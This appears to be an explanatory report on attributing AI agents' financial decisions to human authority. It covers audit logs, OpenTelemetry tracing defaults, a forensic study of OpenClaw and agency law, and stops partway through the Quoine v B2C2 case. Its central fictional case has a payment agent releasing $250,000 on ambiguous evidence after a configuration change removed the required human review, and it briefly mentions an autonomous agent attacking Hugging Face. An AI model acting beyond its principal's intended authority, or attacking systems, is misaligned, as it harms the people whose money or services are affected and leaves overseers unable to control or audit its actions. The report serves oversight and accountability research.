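# Attributing AI agents' financial decisions to human authority through audit logs

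## What would it mean to trace an agent's payment back to a person?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a database search or a payment service. Companies and consumers have begun to let agents place orders and release payments. An audit log records what happened in a system and when, and auditors, regulators and the parties to a dispute use it to find out who decided what. Attributing a payment means connecting it to a person or body with the authority to make it. This is usually simple when a clerk has pressed a button. It is harder when an agent has acted on a loose instruction and ambiguous evidence, because the log can be completely accurate and still not show whose decision it was.

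AI agents have only recently begun making payments and still handle few transactions. According to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, several personal assistants, including Meta's Muse, became able to buy with users' cards in autumn 2026. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking such purchases, while cards from Citigroup and Bank of America work with agents if the customer turns the feature on. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, released in November 2026, still requires the user to approve each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that requirement to disappear because an agent that needs approval every time only speeds up checkout. People would then approve an instruction once, and the agent would work out the individual transactions.

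### A payment at 14:23:07

Suppose a payments firm holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive, and uses an agent to decide when to pay the seller. At 14:23:07 the agent releases $250,000 to a seller, giving "verified delivery" as the reason. Its evidence is a carrier's scan and a message from the buyer, "I see it has arrived", which may mean that the buyer has the goods or has only read the carrier's notice. The agent reports a confidence of 0.87.

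The firm's head of payments approved a policy requiring human review of any release above $100,000. Operations staff later set the system to release up to $500,000 automatically during business hours when confidence exceeds 0.85. The log entry for the payment contains only "agent released payment, delivery verified, confidence 0.87". If the buyer complains next week that nothing arrived, someone will ask the firm who authorized the release.

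The case is fictional but adapts a practitioner's account from January 2026. In *When AI Agents Sign Transactions*, Rav (2026) describes reviewing an agent at a "large financial institution" that triggered payments between a cryptocurrency exchange service, a custody system and a settlement ledger. The design documents called for human oversight above $100,000. Over time, "verified delivery" changed from a yes-or-no fact to a confidence score, and operations staff allowed automatic release of payments below $500,000 when confidence exceeded 85%. The agent then released $2.3 million at 87% confidence.

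Outsiders cannot check this account, because Rav names no institution and publishes no documents. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. The $2.3 million payment is more than four times the limit below which the agent could act alone, and Rav does not explain how it got through. The $250,000 in the fictional case comes from a test scenario in the same article and does fall under the limit. The account is still useful because it describes a believable pattern, in which a series of configuration changes, each reasonable enough by itself, removed the human review that everyone had signed off on, and no one updated the design document.

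### From an instruction to a settled payment

A language model only produces text. For it to pay anyone, another program has to send it input and act on its output. That program is the harness, and it usually writes the log as well. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A payment agent built on the same loop would go through these steps:

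1. Someone at the firm writes a standing instruction to release a payment once delivery is verified.
2. When there is something to decide, the harness puts together a text for the model. It contains the instruction, a description of the available tools, and whatever messages and data have come in. This text is the context window. (Engineers also use the term for the maximum length of the text, which is how Bolin defines it.)
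3. The model generates an output. This is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to look up the carrier's scan.
4. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop can repeat many times before the model's output is a request to release $250,000.
5. The harness passes that request to a payment service, which checks it and starts the transfer. Settlement is the point at which the money has actually moved from one account to the other.

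Two features of this loop matter for attribution. First, the context window mixes material from people with different levels of authority. In Codex, each item carries a role, ranked from system to developer to user, but the model receives everything as one long text. A buyer's chat message and a rule from the head of payments can be a few lines apart. Second, when the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so a late decision may be based on a condensed version of the early evidence. The firm's log entry doesn't show what the context window held at 14:23:07, or whether it included the $100,000 rule.

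The other feature is the gap between a model's output and its effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message is "Your flight has been booked", though what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. "Agent released payment" is similarly ambiguous. It could describe the model's request, the harness's call to the payment service, or a completed settlement. The agent in Rav's account triggered a release process but never moved funds itself, and the people who reviewed the design took some comfort from that.

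### Five questions inside "who authorized this?"

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here most obviously the payments firm. Authentication establishes which person, account or program is making a request. Authorization is permission, from someone entitled to give it, for a particular action or class of actions. Intent is what the principal wanted done. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) cover identification, authentication, authorization and auditing under separate headings in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST. Under auditing, they ask the industry, as an open question, how to bind an agent's actions back to human authorization.

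In everyday speech "who authorized this?" covers all of that and more. For an agent's payment it helps to pull five questions apart:

- Which program acted?
- Whose permission did it hold?
- What did that permission cover?
- How did the agent interpret it?
- Who answers for the result?

Ordinary security controls mostly identify which program acted, and even that identification can be weak. A program typically identifies itself with a credential, such as a secret key. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that a static key does not prove identity, because anyone who gets hold of it can use it. People also hand their own credentials to agents, and then the agent's actions look like theirs. An entry in the firm's log that names an agent may therefore mean only that a request arrived with the agent's key.

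Even if the right party holds the key, the agent still needs someone's permission, and possession of the key does not show who gave it or for what. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that work under standing instructions, argues that holding a user's credential is insufficient evidence that the user authorized a given action. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) therefore proposes a record with separate fields for the agent's identifier and for the named human owner and approving body behind it. The identifier shows which agent acted but cannot show who is responsible, since neither a key nor a registered agent is a legal person.

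The firm's documents conflict on whether the agent had permission to make this payment. The $250,000 release is above the $100,000 at which the policy requires a human but below the $500,000 that the operations setting allows. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Here the actual and intended scope differ, because the setting determined what the agent could do, while the policy is the better evidence of what the head of payments meant it to do. Whether the policy or the setting governed the payment depends on if operations staff had the authority to change the limit.

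An agent can also stay within every limit and still misinterpret the instruction. Wagman imagines a family that asks for a holiday within $5,000 and gets nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorized and every merchant delivered, but Wagman writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". In the payments case, the agent had to judge whether a scan plus an ambiguous message amounted to "verified delivery". Explaining how it arrived at 0.87 is a separate and hard problem.

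Law and contract partly determine who is responsible for the result. The answer to this question can differ from the answers to all the others, since a firm may have to cover a loss that no one in it chose. Wagman argues that no rule currently decides who bears the loss when an agent spends within its limits but against the user's wishes.

An organisation can do well on one of these questions and badly on the next. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) report on agents that carried out identity checks for a consumer credit product. They treat giving an agent an identity and attributing a decision as separate problems, and their deployment had trouble with both. The agents ran on service accounts with far more permissions than any one task needed. The system logged the agents' tool calls, but staff could not match them to customer cases. This came to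 light through internal audit or observation in production, not through an attack.

### The candidates

In the payments case there are five people or groups whom someone might name.

The buyer supplied the money and wrote the message. If "I see it has arrived" was an acknowledgement of receipt, the buyer came close to approving the release. But a person who writes a casual line in a chat may not realize it will count towards a $250,000 payment, and the buyer never specified what would count as delivery.

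The seller has the weakest claim to have authorized anything, because the seller has no authority over the buyer's money. The seller still belongs on the list because they gain from the release and may have influenced the evidence, for instance by choosing the carrier.

The head of payments holds the authority by position, and a regulator would probably call them first. But they are known to have approved only a policy under which a human should have reviewed the payment.

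The operations staff made the change that let the payment through. Of all the human acts in the case, theirs had the most direct effect on the payment. They set the figures of $500,000 and 0.85, but they did not choose this seller or see this message. Whether they were entitled to change the limit is unsettled.

Finally, the payment could be traced to the firm, which owns the agent, credential and payment system. The firm is plausibly responsible for putting things right, but naming it doesn't identify who within it made the decision.

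Consumer payments involve more parties. The documentation for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in 2025, lists the agent's developer, the card issuer, the payment processor and the software layer that coordinates the agents.

Rav considers a similar set of participants and concludes that nobody authorized the payment. That seems too strong, at least for this case. Somebody wrote the instruction, somebody approved a policy, and somebody entered the 0.85, so each made part of the decision. But no human concluded from this particular message that the goods had arrived, and the dispute is about that conclusion.

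### Why an explicit command is easier

Without an agent, the head of payments would make the same payment by logging in, opening a screen that shows the seller's name and $250,000, and pressing "release". The login would identify the account. The permission would be the head's own, and it would cover this payment because the screen names it. No software would have to work out what the head wanted, and the firm would know whom to ask about it. Because this single act settles nearly everything, existing payment systems could rely on a human's direct involvement for authentication, authorization and liability, as the first version of AP2 observed.

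The command leaves a few questions open. A thief may have used the login, and the firm may bear the loss no matter who pressed the button. The decision to pay may also still rest on judgment, since the head may have relied on the same doubtful message. But in that case a person with authority made the judgment and can be called on to defend it.

When the agent has to interpret an instruction, the answers lie with different people, who acted at different times and mostly had never heard of this seller. The difficulty comes from interpretation rather than automation, since firms automated payments long before language models existed and nobody thought a standing order lacked an author. If the rule had been "pay when the carrier's status field reads *delivered*", whoever approved it would have decided this case in advance, because anyone applying the rule to the field would get the same result.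 "Pay when delivery is verified" leaves the agent to decide what counts as verification. Even the operations setting leaves room for judgment, because it requires a score above 0.85 but doesn't specify what goes into the score.

American Express faces the same limit in its commercial plans. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the company plans to protect customers against charges that result from an agent's error if it has received a record of what the customer asked for. (American Express calls this record the customer's "purchase intent", so it uses "intent" to mean the record as well as what the customer wants.) A merchant's name or a maximum budget is easy to record and check, but the company warns that claims may be unavailable where the intent is subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". "Verified delivery" falls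 in between. Whether the goods arrived is a matter of fact, but someone has to choose how much evidence should count as verification, and the firm has no record of anyone making that choice.

Lawyers expect disputes over what customers told their agents to do. A law-firm article on Mondaq gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair they would never have picked. Payment disputes have tended to depend on whether the customer approved the transaction, but the harder question now may be whether anyone can prove what the customer's instructions were.

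Tracing a payment back to a person requires a chain that someone can follow. *Artificial Id* describes one that runs from the user's delegation, through the agent's identity and its authority at that moment, to the action it selected, the tool it used and the effect in the outside world. In that account, the chain need not expose the model's private reasoning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the task and the constraints that applied, and suggests examining all this at the moment of the tool call. The firm's log entry contains the selected action and perhaps its effect, but none of the earlier links. It also comes from the agent's own side of the transaction. This is normal, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that by default no other source records each action an agent takes, and that an agent often records its own approvals too.

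## What do ordinary logs record, and what do they leave out?

Besides the agent's one-line log entry, a firm like the one in the payments case would normally have an access log, an entry in the payment system, an application trace and a chat transcript. Firms keep these mostly for purposes such as security, bookkeeping and finding faults. Together, the records show a good deal about the $250,000 release but very little about who approved it.

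### Four logs of one payment

For each request to a service, the access log records the account or key used, the address the request came from, the time, and whether the service allowed it. The entry for 14:23:07 establishes that a program presented the agent's key to the payment service.

The payment system entry contains the amount, the two accounts, a reference number and a status. The status shows whether the transfer settled, which "agent released payment" leaves unclear. The entry may also name whoever initiated the payment, but the system takes that name from the credential.

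The application trace lists the steps the software took, in order and with their durations. It can show that the agent looked up the carrier's scan before it requested the release. How much more it shows depends on settings chosen at installation.

The chat transcript records the buyer's exact words, "I see it has arrived", and the time of the message. It cannot show what the buyer meant, or whether the harness had added the message to the model's context window before the model decided to pay.

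An investigator then has to match the four records. The trace may have one identifier for the tool call and the payment system another for the transfer, and matching them by time is risky if the agent released forty payments that afternoon. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the correlation problem, and adds that intermediate agents may summarise or discard the task a human approved and that some logs may no longer exist when they are needed. The result is an "attribution gap", in which calls carry a valid identity but nobody can connect them to a human-authorized task. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

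Another company may also hold some of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that a service harmed by an agent can see the agent's actions and the accounts they came from, while the model's vendor holds the logs that identify the customer. The vendor has no efficient way to find the right session from an outsider's report. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company contained the attack and began reconstructing it. OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. The payments firm knows which agent is its own, but an outside bank or carrier that received a strange request from that agent might not know it belonged to the firm.

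### When the agent uses someone else's login

The access log and the payment entry identify the owner of the credential, who may not be the one who used it. Suppose the firm had saved time by giving its agent an operations clerk's login. Both records would then show the clerk releasing the payment at 14:23:07, even though the agent did it. This is worse than a missing record, because it would point an investigator to the wrong person.

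A log that identifies callers by credential cannot distinguish two callers who share one. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that every downstream log has this problem. Their company, Aurite AI, builds software to control agents, but the argument doesn't depend on their product. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) likewise reports that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf in the same form as the user's own action.

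A shared service account, a login for programs rather than people, causes a milder version of the problem. If the payment agent, a nightly batch job and two engineers all use the same account, the log shows only that one of them released the payment. The investigator needs other evidence, such as the network address or the application trace, to determine which one.

Both arrangements seem to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that more than two thirds of organisations in its survey cannot clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from those of humans. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, 43% of organisations in the survey used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under human identities, and 52% used workload identities, which belong to a particular running program. Many organisations evidently mix methods, since these figures total more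 than 100%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the survey had 228 responses and, according to SecurityBrief UK, the identity-management company Aembit funded it and helped write the questions.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes a credential with separate identifiers for the human and the agent, so that the service receiving a request can log both. The firm's access log could then identify the payment agent and the person it acted for, but it still wouldn't show whether that person wanted this seller paid.

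### What tracing tools capture by default

The application trace seems to be the best place to find the evidence an agent used and the instructions it received. Many tools produce traces in formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. A trace consists of spans, each describing one timed step, such as a call to a model or a tool.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, though tools should offer the option. For a tool call, the only field required in every case is the type of operation. The conventions recommend adding the tool's name and an identifier for the call, but the arguments and result are recorded only if someone turns that option on.

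In the payments case, the arguments would include the seller and the amount. A default trace might therefore show that a tool named "release_payment" ran at 14:23:07 and returned no error, but not that it paid $250,000 or to whom. The model call has the same problem. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording the number of tokens, the small units in which a model processes text, but makes recording the text itself optional. The firm could learn that the model had received 6,000 tokens but not whether they included the $100,000 rule.

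These defaults are sensible because prompts are often large and may contain personal data. Most engineers use traces to find slow or failing steps, and model names, token counts and durations are enough for that. For example, OpenTelemetry's developer guide, *Inside the LLM Call*, opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data jobs, follows the same approach and emits no prompt or completion text unless the operator opts in.

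Turning on content capture would help the payments firm a great deal. For production systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, under its own access controls, with a reference to it in the trace. Even then, the stored text may differ from what the model received, because the conventions allow tools to shorten messages and a firm's own code to alter them before storage.

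A bigger limitation for attribution is that the conventions' fields for a tool call, including the optional ones, include none for the person the agent acted for, an approver or the policy that applied. A firm can add its own fields, but it has to anticipate the need for them. The standard is also still changing. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and they had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

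### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested how much an investigator could find out from an agent that stores whole conversations. They used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can send emails, control a browser and execute commands.

The researchers first read the source code to learn where the program might store data. They then installed it on a virtual Linux machine, set it up and gave it various requests, saving a copy of the whole disk after each step. Software compared each copy with the one before and listed the files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or timestamp. After filtering out background activity, the researchers opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed in. Because they knew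 which action came between consecutive copies, they could match each trace to the action that produced it.

OpenClaw's session transcripts contained the user's messages, the model's replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript and left it on the disk. Backups of the configuration file showed roughly which settings had applied at a given time, which the payments firm would need to know to date the change to $500,000 and 0.85. For some models, the transcripts also included reasoning, usually as a summary from the model's provider that may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

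OpenClaw does not store the context window, so investigators can only approximate it from the transcript and from the instruction and memory files on disk. A user may have edited those files since, and the transcript would not show the edit.

OpenClaw also kept no explicit record of which capabilities the agent had at a given moment. Its runtime log listed the tools offered to the model but didn't link the list to a session, and the program deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it next starts. If a buyer complained a week later, the log would probably be gone. The missing record matters for responsibility because an agent that had a "request human review" tool and didn't use it failed differently from an agent that never had one.

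Identical requests could also leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of tasks that it checks periodically. They attribute such differences to randomness in the model's output, small changes in the context and varying responses from outside services. Configuration files and folder layouts, which ordinary code produces, stayed the same from run to run. A missing scheduled job therefore doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder. Running the payment agent again on the same scan and message wouldn't establish why it paid the first time, either.

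The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and leaves out memory and network traffic. Other agents may keep more records than OpenClaw, but some keep fewer. An earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's multi-agent framework, recovered no structured records of tool calls.

For attribution, Gruber and Hilgert propose placing each action in one of four classes:

- directly instructed by the user
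- derived by interpretation from an ambiguous instruction
- started by the agent on its own
- indeterminate

The $250,000 release counts as an interpreted instruction if the standing instruction and the buyer's message have both survived. Nobody told the agent to pay this seller, but it had a standing instruction to pay on verified delivery. An investigator with only the firm's log entry would have to call the release indeterminate, because the entry does not include that instruction.

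The scheme fits a personal assistant better than a payment agent. OpenClaw typically serves one owner, so it is clear who "the user" is. In the payment case, the payments firm wrote the standing instruction and the buyer wrote the message, which the firm might argue was itself a direct instruction to pay. The four classes describe how much the agent interpreted, but not whose words it interpreted or whether that person had any authority over the money.

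### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives what the records must contain from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. A defensible verdict identifies an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part corresponds to a dimension with two measures.

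| Dimension | The auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record covers; total amount of unrecorded activity |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the point when the record reveals it |
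| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the originating principal; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures; time needed to verify the record |

The paired measures detect different failures. The firm's log entry mentions the release, so that action counts as covered, but the entry scores badly on fields because it lacks the amount and the seller. Nian and colleagues call an agent's run auditable if it meets a minimum on seven of the ten measures, all except detection delay, chain length and verification time. They don't say where to set the minimums, which would presumably be higher for $250,000 payments than for restaurant bookings.

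Their formal result on policy checkability applies to structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check against recorded fields. Checking a log against such a policy can show that the action complied, show that it violated the policy, or leave the question undecidable, meaning that the surviving records are not enough to settle it.

To decide the policy, an auditor must find every field it requires somewhere in the records of the steps that could supply those fields. If any required field is missing from all of these records, the policy is undecidable.

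The head of payments requires a human to review any release above $100,000. If reviewers record their decision as an approval, F contains the amount and the approval, and S contains the release and any approval step before it. The payment system entry lists the amount as $250,000, so the rule applies, but none of the firm's logs has an approval field.

These records would be the same whether a manager looked at the case at 14:20 and clicked "approve" in a tool that logs nothing, or nobody looked at it. In the constructed case nobody looked, but an auditor cannot establish that from these logs. More trace entries with token counts and durations would not help, because none of them would contain the missing field.

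The operations setting, by contrast, is easy to check. The amount, the timestamp and the 0.87 are all on record, so the payment complied if 14:23:07 fell on a working day. If these two rules make up the policy set, the share of decidable policies is one half. The firm can prove that the agent obeyed the limit operations staff entered, but it cannot show whether anyone obeyed the rule that the head of payments approved.

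A blank approval field is much more informative than a missing one. If the system always created the field and filled it whenever someone approved, a blank would mean that nobody had, and the verdict on the $100,000 rule would be "violated". Nian and colleagues face a related problem with phases of a run, because their coverage measure cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

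Nian and colleagues say themselves that the result is not deep, and it follows mostly from how they define a required field. Read literally, the result is also slightly too strong, because a $50,000 release plainly complies with the $100,000 rule whether or not the log has the approval field. F should therefore include only the fields that matter given the facts already known. Even with this correction, someone has to list the firm's rules and check that the log has a field for everything they mention before the agent makes its first payment.

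### Adding the missing record, or recovering it later

Nian and colleagues support their case with results from three tools that members of their group built. One scans source code for security weaknesses and reported 617 in six open-source agent projects. This is indirect evidence about logging, since a project can be insecure and still keep good records. Raw counts from such scans can also overstate the number of real weaknesses. A later version of the tool produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, and automatic triage classed 615 as likely false positives.

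Aegis is a program that intercepts a model's tool calls before they run. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for human review, and records the arguments, output, time and decision. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks selected by the researchers and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

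If the payments firm had put the $100,000 rule into such a program, the release would have waited for a reviewer and the approval would have been recorded as a separate event. Speed is therefore not a good reason to leave out the approval field. However, Aegis only partly records responsibility, because it captures the program that made the call and its session but not the full chain of delegation behind them.

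The third tool, implicit execution tracing, is for cases where the logs are gone. It slightly shifts each agent's word choices according to a secret key as the agent writes. An auditor who holds the keys can later scan the finished text for these statistical patterns and estimate which agent wrote which part, even if someone has removed all names and turn boundaries.

In tests on groups of four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Its reconstruction of the order of the agents' contributions scored 0.91 to 0.95 for similarity.

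In a separate stress test with all agent identifiers removed, "agent-level attribution" reached only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the comparison methods. *Auditable Agents* leaves the details of that measure to a companion paper. If it is the share of agents named correctly, guessing among four to six agents would do about as well, although the other methods' near-zero scores suggest a stricter measure. The tests also covered accidental damage to records, but Nian and colleagues list deliberate attempts to defeat the method as an open problem.

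For the $250,000 release, the method could at most confirm that the firm's agent wrote the words "verified delivery", and only if the firm had built in the keys beforehand. It identifies the program that wrote a text but has no access to what people did. Nian and colleagues state that if a field was left out of every entry and left no other trace, no later analysis can restore it. The firm would have to ask its managers whether one of them approved the payment at 14:20.

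## Whose authority does the law look for?

A payment may bind a firm even if every manager denies having authorized it. Courts have long had to decide what a business owes when a subordinate acts without explicit permission, and many of the rules they developed attribute an act to someone who never intended it. These rules depend on different facts, so a record that settles the question under one rule can be useless under another.

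### What a human agent may do

In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The main US reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. It calls the permission a principal gives an agent "actual authority".

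Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, lets a human agent do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The agent's authority depends on how the agent "reasonably understands" those words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the circumstances the agent had notice of and the agent's duty to put the principal's interests first.

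*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an employer who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. The employer never chose a courier, but the assistant probably had authority to choose one, because the errand was urgent and the employer gave no other direction. A principal who leaves an agent this much discretion may regret it, but is still bound by the agent's reasonable choice.

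The agent's own belief can also narrow the authority. In one of the casebook's problems, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques. Under a line on the back of one cheque, anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the payer. The manager believes the job is only to deposit cheques. Under the Restatement's test, the manager therefore has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims, despite having permission to endorse the cheque.

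Suppose the payments firm had employed a clerk instead of an AI agent. The clerk could reasonably have released $250,000 alone after seeing only the operations setting, but not if they knew only the $100,000 policy. A policy that never left the head of payments' files would not count against the clerk, so the record has to show which instructions had reached the clerk by 14:23:07.

The same test applies to the operations staff, who are human agents of the firm, so this part of the case raises no issues specific to AI. The test is whether they reasonably believed that they could raise the limit. Their job descriptions, earlier changes that the head of payments had accepted, and any messages about this change would help to answer that.

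### What the seller could see, and what the firm did next

The doctrine of apparent authority protects outsiders who, like the seller, had no access to the firm's internal instructions. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), the doctrine depends on the outsider's reasonable belief rather than the agent's, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did.

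Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she can sign contracts for the bar. Her word alone would not be enough, but the bar's decision to make her its manager might be. By the same reasoning, a message from the payment agent saying that it is authorized to release the money proves little. It would help the seller much more if the firm had told sellers in its terms that its system releases payments automatically. The relevant records are therefore the firm's terms, public statements and past dealings with this seller. The $100,000 policy matters only if the seller knew of it or had reason to suspect it.

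A firm that made no such statement may still be liable by estoppel. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* applies estoppel to someone who carelessly caused an outsider's belief, or who knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The outsider must have relied on the belief to their detriment, for instance by shipping a second consignment.

A principal can also adopt an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It generally requires knowledge of the material facts, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. The firm might ratify the release by telling the seller that the payment stands. Ratification would depend on what the firm's people knew after 14:23:07 and how they responded. A weekly report listing the release as "delivery verified" could show that a manager saw the payment and raised no objection,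 but not that the manager knew about the ambiguous message.

### Can software read an instruction reasonably?

The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the payment agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to keep treating software as an instrument rather than a legal person, since it cannot pay damages or appear in court. The firm still expects agency law to be one of the main frameworks that courts use. *The Next AI Frontier*, published by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in October 2025, noted that courts had yet to apply common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems.

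The part of the test that depends on what the agent knew or believed is hard to apply to AI agents. The photographer's manager can testify about what she understood her job to be. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that researchers are still working on the question.

The objective part is easier to apply to AI agents. A court could ask how a reasonable person would have read the same instruction with the same information. Kolt cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can ascribe intentions to AI agents and apply objective standards to them without finding that they actually have intentions. In the payments case, the court would ask whether a competent clerk would have treated a scan and "I see it has arrived" as verified delivery before releasing $250,000. Many would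 have phoned the buyer first. But the court would also need to know what else was in the agent's context window, which the firm's logs do not preserve.

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than as law to apply directly to software. Engineers can meet that specification by other means, including limits in the interfaces through which an agent reaches other systems. A payment service that rejected any release above $100,000 without human approval would have stopped this payment however the agent read its instructions. Such limits work well for amounts but help much less with "verified delivery", because an interface can require a message from the buyer but cannot easily determine what the buyer meant by it.

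There is also some doubt about whose reading of a message the agent applies. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that developers have a persistent and largely hidden influence on what an AI agent does for its user, and that agency law lacks the tools to deal with this. If the model tends to read casual messages as confirmations, that tendency may come from its training rather than from a choice made by anyone at the payments firm.

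### Statutes that treat the program as a tool

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by writing rules that don't depend on what the program understood. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which nearly every state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of initiating an action or responding to a message without review by an individual. Despite the name, this is a tool, not an agent in the Restatement's sense. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms.

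The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and allows any kind of proof, including evidence that a security procedure worked. Attribution depends mainly on whose system produced the message. UETA's official comment discusses the possibility of programs that learn from experience and leaves courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

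The UN's trade law commission adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only where a state enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide's criteria for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its parameters and who benefited. The person need not have known about the individual operation, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

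On these criteria, the $250,000 release is clearly attributable to the firm, because the firm deployed the agent and its staff set the limits. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when a system acts. One suggestion was to look at how the system was programmed and put into operation, but the drafters left the matter to judges.

Attribution under Article 7 doesn't settle liability. Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party could not rely on an automated action if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that this person did not expect it. The payments firm would struggle to show that it could not reasonably have expected the action, because its own setting allowed releases of up to $500,000. It might have a stronger case if the agent had never before treated a casual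 message as proof of delivery and the seller knew the goods were still in the warehouse. To use the rule, the firm would need records of the system's settings and earlier decisions, and evidence of what the seller knew.

Businesses can also settle such matters by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses, which the European Law Institute had not adopted as of May 2026.

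### *Quoine v B2C2*: the programmer's state of mind

Some rules of contract law require a court to determine what someone knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered how to do this when two programs had made the contract.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell to keep trading going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that generated these offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

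The best price available came from B2C2, a trading company. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever the exchange, Quoine, supplied too few orders to calculate a price. The programs made 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04, and B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine's terms described filled orders as irreversible, but it cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

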